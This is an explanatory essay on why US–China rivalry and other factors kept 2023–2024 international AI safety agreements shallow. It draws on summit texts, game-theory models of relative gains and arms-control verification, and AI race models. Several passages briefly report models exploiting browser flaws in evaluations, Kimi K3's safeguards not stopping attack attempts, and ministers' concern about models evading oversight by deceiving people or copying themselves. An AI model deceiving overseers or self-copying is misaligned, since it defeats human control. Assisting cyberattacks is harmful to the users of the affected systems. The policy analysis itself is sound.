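# US–China Competition and the Limits of Global AI Safety Agreements, 2023–2024

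## What was being negotiated, and who was at the table

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, held at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, and the United States and China both endorsed the joint statement. Over the following year, governments met again in Seoul and at the United Nations, and American and Chinese officials held their own talks in Geneva. These meetings produced declarations, resolutions and company pledges, but no government accepted a binding limit on the most capable AI systems that its companies could build.

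Rivalry between the United States and China is the usual explanation for the limits of global AI safety agreements, but it is unclear how much it accounts for. Each government expected AI to make it stronger, and neither wanted to accept restrictions that the other did not. Britain and the United States also competed, more mildly, to lead the new field of AI safety. But governments also had reasons to hold back that had little to do with rivals. Nobody yet knew how to test AI systems well, and few states had binding rules for them even at home.

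### Frontier AI, compute, export controls, safety institutes

The summit dealt with *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants' joint text published by the UK government, describes these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. In October 2023 GO-Science, the office that advises the British government on science, took the term to mean mainly huge neural networks built on the transformer design, the kind behind ChatGPT. Models that counted as frontier AI at Bletchley are now far behind, so a promise about "the frontier" applies to different models from one year to the next.

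*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company using 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 96 days. That speed is roughly what a leading AI chip managed in 2023. Compute appeals to regulators because it depends on chips, which a state can count and stop at a border.

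*Export controls* are rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. A Chinese company can get round them by renting chips in a data centre in a third country. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Washington moved against this with a further licensing rule on 19 November 2026. People familiar with the matter told the paper that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, now releases a major model every six months and expects to need a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing.

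An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Without one, a government knows little about a model's dangers beyond what the developer discloses. Britain launched its institute around the time of the summit, and ministers told Parliament that it was the first in the world. The United States announced its own the same week. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

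### Four kinds of commitment

Governments and companies made commitments in 2023 and 2024 that are loosely called agreements. These commitments differ in who made them and in what happens if someone breaks them.

A declaration is a joint statement of what governments believe and intend. The Bletchley Declaration is the standard example. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, while recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". It would be hard to show that any signatory had broken the declaration, which helps explain why so many governments could sign it. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024.

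In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a voluntary pledge to the White House to test their systems for security before release and to let outsiders do some of the testing. The administration could embarrass a company that broke the pledge, but it gained no new power to fine one.

In a joint activity, governments work together to produce a finding. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one example. In July 2026 the two institutes gave Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. At worst, such a flaw lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also tested the model on a simulated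 company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The results are preliminary because the way the institutes had to host the model limited which tests they could run. Joint testing requires more of governments than a declaration does, because the partners have to share tests they might prefer to keep to themselves. In this case, two close allies were testing a Chinese company's model.

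In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty is binding under international law on parties that ratify it, and requires them to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit how capable AI models may be. China took no part in negotiating it.

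### The dangers governments named

At Bletchley, the governments were particularly worried about deliberate misuse of frontier models and about loss of control, where a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it. In their declaration, which the UK government published, they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern and also mentioned disinformation. The fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The governments wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

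Of the summit's documents, only the declaration records what the United States and China both accepted. The others are more detailed but carry less authority. The UK government's discussion paper on the risks, *Frontier AI*, includes a note that it did not represent government policy. The UK government also published notes of the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), with a similar disclaimer.

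Researchers have now demonstrated the cyber danger. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment in which a model called GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers ran the test offline, so it harmed no users. GLM 5.3 comes from the Chinese company Z.AI and is an *open-weight* model, which means the developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download and run such a model, and no government can recall it. In an earlier issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight model on cyber tasks level with the best closed models of six to seven months before.

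### Why both powers had to be in the room

An agreement without the United States would leave out the most capable AI models. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier from 2023 into early 2026 was American. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving some 18% for all other countries, including Britain.

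Despite those numbers, leaving China out of an agreement would be risky, because Chinese developers catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that over the same period, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. If Washington and its allies had agreed to hold back some dangerous capability, the agreement would at first have covered every model that had it. About seven months later, if the average held, a company outside the agreement would have had it too, and could have published the weights. The 10% also understates the computing power available to Chinese companies, because it counts chips by location and leaves out what those companies rent abroad.

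The size of the gap between the two countries depends largely on how it is measured. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another leading Chinese developer, was about eight months behind the frontier. The same month, Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Both figures can be right, because when test scores bunch together near the top, a model can be most of a year behind and still score only a few points lower. The lag in months is more useful for judging what an agreement would leave uncovered, since it indicates how long a restraint would last if only one side observed it.

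### What each government wanted

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that Britain called the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Britain also wanted to be seen as the convener. The UK government's press release (2023) called the declaration a world first and stressed that Britain had brought together leading AI nations, including the United States and China.

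The United States wanted to keep its technological lead and deny China's military the best chips. It preferred to settle the details of AI safety with its own companies and allies, but was open to a narrower conversation with China about the most serious risks. China wanted an equal say in writing the rules, preferably at the United Nations, and an end to the US chip controls. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China declared its opposition to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development. The two governments held opposing positions on chips, which the Bletchley Declaration does not mention.

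The main events of the period, starting with the first chip controls:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States tightens the chip rules. |
| 18 October 2023 | President Xi Jinping announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration. |
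| 15 November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi meet in California and agree to hold talks on AI. |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. |
| 1 April 2024 | Britain and the United States agree to work together on testing advanced models. |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva. |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain host the second AI summit, in Seoul. |
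| 1 July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity. |
| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature. |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| 20–21 November 2024 | An international network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco. |

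### The gap in late 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close enough to the leading American models for Axios to run the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46 and the best American model at 58. Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder that month, and the gap on the old tests was only 3 points. On the new tests, the gap then grew from 12 points to 18 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. On 6 December, the essay *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") gave the scores as 47 and 65, with no Chinese model in the top ten (祁, 2026).

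## Why rivals settle for shallow agreements

A government that leads its rival in AI by only a few months has reason to be careful about joint work, even on AI safety, because the rival may learn more from it. Political scientists were debating this problem decades before anyone negotiated over AI. They were mostly thinking about tariffs and missiles, but their arguments apply fairly well to AI.

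### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The older debate starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 15, but each would lose only 3 if both cooperated every time. Liberal institutionalists, a group of international relations theorists, found that difference encouraging because states deal with each other repeatedly and international institutions can give them the information they need to keep cooperating.

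Joseph Grieco replied in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, that this school had misunderstood what it means to have no authority above states. In a passage that Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes, Grieco wrote that a state's fundamental goal is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it if the deal would benefit its partner more. This is a concern with *relative gains*, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival, as distinct from what it gains in itself. Grieco expressed it as a formula:

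U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two payoffs. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

Lieshout pointed out that Grieco's formula allows some deals that his prose rules out. Suppose a state would get 25 from a deal and its partner 60. According to Grieco's prose, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is still positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout also complained that Grieco had ignored what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits more. That objection has some force for AI, since a government that takes catastrophic risk seriously can't treat the absence of an agreement as harmless.

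In one of two further replies in 1991, Duncan Snidal modelled cooperation among different numbers of states and found that relative gains matter less as the number grows. If there are only two states, each loses position when the other gains, but if there are many, a state that stays out of a deal also falls behind everyone who joined. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and it gives only limited reason for optimism about frontier AI because the United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's computing power.

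Robert Powell objected to the terms of the debate over absolute and relative gains. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopoly or has a hundred competitors, and they explain its behaviour by its situation. Powell wanted to treat states the same way. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains that he regarded the worry about relative gains as an effect of the security environment, such as whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If so, that worry needs to be explained and can't simply be assumed whenever an agreement fails.

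Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it omitted other reasons a state might mind a gap in gains. He accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist case, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the result did not depend on them. For AI, Powell's point is probably the most useful, because it allows concern about relative gains to vary by subject. A government might not mind a rival learning to label AI-generated images, but mind a great deal if it learned to find software flaws.

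### An illustrative example

Suppose a leader and a follower in AI are considering a deep agreement to test each other's models. Testing would give each side a safety benefit of 10. Each would also learn about the other's technology, which would be worth 6 to the follower, who has more to learn, and 1 to the leader. Each side's total benefit falls by *w* times what its rival gains from learning, where *w* is how much it minds that gain. The leader ends up with 10 + 1 − 6*w*, or 11 − 6*w*, and the follower with 10 + 6 − *w*, or 16 − *w*. Alternatively, they could sign a shallow declaration, which would give each side 3 and teach neither anything.

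| w | Leader, deep agreement | Follower, deep agreement | Either side, declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 4/3 | 3 | 14⅔ | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 14 | 3 |

Once *w* exceeds 4/3, the leader prefers the declaration. At *w* = 2 it would rather have no agreement than the deep one, while the follower still much prefers the deep agreement (14 against 3). The declaration is the only text both will sign, although only the leader wanted it to be shallow. Under Grieco's formula, which weighs the whole gap in payoffs and not just what the rival learns, the leader also switches to the declaration, once *k* exceeds 1.6.

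These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out much, including side payments. At w = 2, the leader would lose 4 and the follower would gain 11 by moving from the declaration to the deep agreement, so the follower could offer a concession worth 5 on another issue and both would be better off. The example also assumes that both sides keep their word and know in advance what testing would reveal. In practice, neither side would know this, and a government might exaggerate its worries to get better terms.

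The follower may also be less keen on an agreement than the example suggests. If it expects to catch up, it has little reason to sign one that would keep it in second place. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

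### Promises that are easy to keep

Governments generally do what their treaties require. In the 1990s some scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. When a state fell short, these scholars blamed vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changes outside its control, and recommended helping the state rather than punishing it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspected that states complied with treaties because they were choosing easy ones. They imagined a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching. Her district has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, but she counts about as few wrong notes at its concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. To allow for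 this, Downs and colleagues measured the *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would otherwise have done, so they suggested estimating it from the state's position when it signed, or from the trend up to then.

Downs and colleagues also modelled why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and would both benefit from cutting them, but each would do better still if it cheated while the other kept its promise. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even a threat to suspend it forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern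 holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

Many Cold War arms control agreements required little of either side. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the Americans were not building any at the time, and the Soviets were allowed to finish those they had under construction. A later agreement, SALT II, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues contrast these agreements with the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they consider the most ambitious arms control agreement and the most violated. Two American aircraft carriers were built at nearly 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

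The INF Treaty and START are awkward cases for this argument. The first eliminated a whole class of missiles and the second cut nuclear warheads by about 40%, though neither made much provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that would have built those weapons disappeared, so it is unclear how much the treaties changed. This reply is more convincing for START, which the two countries signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, than for the INF Treaty of 1987. Their main warning still holds, though, and it means that even perfect compliance with an AI declaration would be weak evidence that the declaration had changed anything.

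### When inspection reveals too much

Arms control is often said to fail because states fear secret cheating, which they can't punish unless they detect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this explanation incomplete because it leaves open why more states don't let inspectors in to prove they are complying.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to monitor it. Each round of arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the monitor still has a probability τ of detecting the attempt, and τ is higher if the arming state has opened itself to inspection. The two states can avoid an arms race or a war by making a deal, and the monitor can offer up to *S*, the value that the deal saves, as a reward for compliance. Compliance is worthwhile if

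δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where *G* is how much better off the state would be armed than caught and punished, and δ discounts the next round. The left side is the reward that a cheat risks losing, multiplied by the chance that the monitor finds out. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Together they set a minimum level of monitoring, which can be called τ_min. If the monitor's own spies and satellites reach that level, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

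If a state's own intelligence can't reliably detect a rival's cheating, the rival has to open up to inspectors, who may then learn things that would be useful in a war. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. An agreement with inspections is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max, where τ_min is the least openness that would deter cheating and τ_max is the level beyond which the monitor would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the deal. If τ_min is greater than τ_max and the monitor's own intelligence is too weak to replace inspections, no workable agreement exists. Suppose, for example, that deterring cheating required a 70% chance of detection, but anything above 50% exposed too many secrets. In that case, friendlier negotiators wouldn't help much, but a less revealing way of checking would.

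Coe and Vaynman also show that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, no matter how quickly a cheating state could gain a decisive weapon. With good enough inspections, the state monitoring the deal would detect the cheating at once and be no worse off than if there had been no deal.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers limited only large warships, which Coe and Vaynman say spies could monitor reliably. But Downs and colleagues present evidence that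 the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, perhaps because it was easier to count ships than to determine their weight.

AI has several of the features that make the trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble with things that are small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian goods, and they name cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. A frontier model is a computer file, and a company may train it in the same data centre that runs its customer service software. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a wider dilemma in which states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Anyone who examined a model closely enough to judge its dangers might also learn how its developer had built it. Data centres are much easier to find and count than models.

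But the trade-off can only block an agreement that both governments otherwise want. At Bletchley and Seoul they never got to arguing over inspectors, so it is difficult to say whether the trade-off stopped them or they did not want limits in the first place. Rivals that fail to agree now may also agree later. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

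### Racing and safety effort

Rivalry may also make developers less careful, whether or not their governments are negotiating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a formal model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to support the worry that a race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

A second illustrative example shows the basic logic. Two equally capable developers can each be careful or hasty. A careful developer's system is safe 90% of the time, and a hasty one's 60%. A hasty developer always finishes before a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. Winning with a safe system is worth 100 to the winner, but if the winner's system is unsafe, both get nothing. The example does not yet specify how much each developer values a safe win by its rival.

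Suppose a rival's win is worth 50. If both sides are careful, each can expect 0.9 × 75 = 67.5. Rushing alone would yield 0.6 × 100 = 60, so neither has a reason to rush while the other is careful. If a rival's win is worth only 20, each can expect 54 when both are careful, so rushing becomes the better choice. Both then rush, and each can expect 36. An agreement only needs to reassure each side that the other is being careful in the first case, but it also needs to punish cheating in the second.

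A developer far enough ahead to win without rushing would get 90 by being careful and 60 by being hasty, so it has no reason to cut corners. The danger comes when the race is close. In 2022, Stafford and colleagues also found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, using a model that Hatz summarises. The model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and an advantage for whoever finishes first.

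Stafford and colleagues also found that investing in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This can happen in the example if a rival's win is again worth 50 and new research raises the safety of a hasty system from 60% to 75%. Rushing alone now brings 75, which beats 67.5, so both developers rush. The chance of disaster rises from 10%, when both were careful, to 25%.

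All this depends on the winner gaining much more than the runner-up. If the runner-up finishes a few months later and gains nearly as much, rivals have far less reason to take the risk.

### Is there a race?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They think starting one would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might provoke a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. They also think American talk of a race could start one. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. If Beijing believes that Washington is racing, it may feel compelled to race too.

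Rendall and colleagues quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that the United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They claim only that China does not appear to be racing in public, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

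Others consider the competition real and want the United States to win it. The political scientist Graham Allison calls it part of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". The Greek historian Thucydides blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would make AI safer, since the leader could use some of it to get safety right and then negotiate from strength. In the race example, a developer that is well ahead does have time to be careful. But Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed both that China would not attack before the United States won the race and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. That lead has averaged seven months, which may not leave much time for safety work.

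The two camps are partly talking about different things. Competition over chips, markets and military uses of AI is well documented. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have worked hard to catch up. There is much less evidence that China is rushing to build superintelligence. Hatz reports that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses.

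Concern about relative gains can narrow an agreement even without a race to superintelligence. Officials need only believe that a rival will use what it learns against them, and that belief may come from a false story. If the story raised the leader's *w* from 1 to 2 in the testing example, the value of the deep agreement would fall from 5 to −1, and the leader would insist on the declaration whatever China intended.

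## What China signed and what it did not at Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, China and the United States endorsed the same declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. The next day, the United States and nine other countries, without China, agreed with leading AI companies to work together on testing new models. Six months later, Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit but signed none of its government texts. The hosts' decisions about whom to invite to each meeting partly explain China's absence from the later agreements. Inviting China at all had been contentious in Britain from the start.

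### The dispute over inviting China

Britain first described the summit as one for "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported. By September 2023, two senior ministers were defending a decision to invite China. One of them, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden, told the paper Britain was still "working through" what part China would play.

Britain's invitation to China came at an awkward time, when allegations of Chinese spying in the British Parliament had just surfaced and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had confronted China's premier at a summit in India. LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* reports that Foreign Secretary James Cleverly justified the invitation by saying Britain should protect its institutions and stay aligned with its partners, but engage with China where that served the national interest.

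Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to urge him to reconsider inviting China. According to The Independent, she argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. She also thought Britain should have applied the reasoning it used to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G phone network. Japan objected too. Huw Roberts wrote in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that Japan was among those who thought it too early to involve China and wanted like-minded countries to reach a consensus first.

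Truss's point about broken promises mattered less because Britain was proposing a declaration, which is hard to break. It would have been a serious point against a treaty that set limits.

Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that China's attendance would also benefit Britain by adding to the summit's standing, since several G7 leaders were expected to stay away. China had accepted, but Chatham House thought it was keeping open the option to withdraw late, particularly after the United States tightened its chip rules on 17 October.

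China took a full part in the first day, but Sunak kept the main session of the second for a smaller group. Dowden explained to Bloomberg TV on the first day that "there are some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join those (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023).

The Chinese delegate's role on the second day is still a little unclear. Reuters reported that Chinese representatives were not included in that day's talks. A day later, China's science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a top-level ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed him among the participants, and he did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, may explain the discrepancy, since it describes China as invited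 only to the ministerial meeting. Wu could have sat with the other technology ministers while Sunak met the smaller group, but neither government has confirmed this.

### What the Bletchley Declaration asks

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Britain was circulating a draft declaration. Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that Sunak wanted governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" and to single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The final text does both. China's participation therefore did not force Britain to drop its strongest language about danger, although other parts of the draft may have changed.

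The signatories were much more cautious about what they would do. In the text the UK government published, they use "we resolve" four times. They resolve to work together on AI that is safe and benefits everyone, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of scientific research, and to keep a global dialogue going. The second comes closest to action. Governments will cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, but each can decide for itself when acting is appropriate.

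The wording on companies is even weaker. The signatories affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They "encourage" all relevant actors to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but no government commits to making its own companies do so. On regulation, the signatories agree that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which is if anything a caution against regulating too much.

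The Bletchley Declaration doesn't limit how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it. It has no provision for inspections and sets no deadlines, though governments look forward to meeting again in 2024. It doesn't cover military AI, although the UK government recorded that participants noted the risk. It also takes no position on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, which participants debated without settling.

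That last question already divided China from some Western governments. Wu spoke on the first day, when he shared a stage with the US commerce secretary. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, saw two signs of tension in the speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, and he declared that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls.

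The declaration accommodated both positions. It refers four times to "existing international fora", a phrase that covers the United Nations, where China preferred to negotiate, and the G7, where the United States had just helped write a code of conduct for AI developers. It also supports helping developing countries build AI capacity, a cause China was promoting.

The Bletchley Declaration had almost no depth for either power by Downs and colleagues' measure, because each government could sign it without changing anything it was doing. The United States already had Biden's executive order, and China had its own detailed rules for new AI technology.

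At Bletchley, China and all the other countries present also supported a more concrete project, an expert report on the science of AI risk. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that each country had committed to nominate experts. The report would review published research, so contributing to it would give away very little to a rival.

### The testing statement of the second day

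The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither China nor any Chinese company among its participants. The ten countries listed are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The EU joined them, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

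The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities, including those that bear on national security, both before and after release. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders test models developed in their countries. They planned to build up their ability to run the tests, develop common methods, and exchange staff. They also planned to share results with other countries where the model would be released, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

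Sharing test results goes further than anything in the declaration, because it gives a government's partners information they could not easily get elsewhere. But the wording is tentative. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and they "will plan to collaborate" with one another. The document includes no dates or named models, and it leaves open what would happen if a model failed.

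British ministers described the statement in bolder terms, with Sunak calling it a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records a minister's claim that participants had jointly agreed that frontier models would be tested before and after release. The minister also reported that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. That is closer to a pledge by the companies than anything in the statement, though someone still has to decide what counts as appropriate.

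Participants at the summit had discussed stronger measures. The UK government's summary, which does not attribute the ideas to particular countries, records that several people wanted voluntary commitments to become law eventually. Some suggested presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, so it would have to pass "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to start testing early in a training run, or wanted an infallible off-switch on any AI used in critical infrastructure. The participants put off all of these measures to later summits.

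The testing statement included none of those ideas, although China had no say in its text. This is evidence that China's presence was not why governments promised so little. Rivalry may still have had an indirect effect, since Washington would have been reluctant to bind its own companies while Chinese developers remained unrestricted.

China is one of 18 countries, out of the 28 behind the Bletchley Declaration, that are missing from the testing statement. The ten that took part are the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain were represented through the EU, but India, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine were not, and none of those four is a rival of the United States in anything like the way China is.

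### Three texts at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and, according to CSIS, used the same invitation list. China did not take part in the leaders' video meeting on the first day but attended the ministers' in-person meeting on the second.

At the leaders' session, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The text, published by the Australian Government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), would have been hard for China to accept. Its signatories support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which China had no part in writing, and call for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values". They also support efforts to set up and link their AI safety institutes.

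An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, describes what those links might involve. Governments might share information about models' capabilities and weaknesses, exchange tests and data, or monitor incidents. They might also promote "appropriate research security practices", presumably to stop sensitive work from leaking, so even friendly governments were considering what cooperation might give away. Here too a British minister was firmer than the text. Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons that members of the new network "will share information about models" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The annex lists this as one of several steps that governments "may" take.

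The Ministerial Statement of 22 May is a better test of China's position because its signatories were much more varied and a Chinese delegation was there. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it, including India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Indonesia. They recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on *thresholds*, the points at which such a risk becomes severe unless someone acts to reduce it. A threshold might be a particular score on a test of weapons knowledge.

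The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers signed only a plan to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. They did not say what a government would do about a model that crossed a threshold. They recognised a role for themselves in managing the risks of frontier models, but mentioned only models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out systems that a military or a company keeps for its own use.

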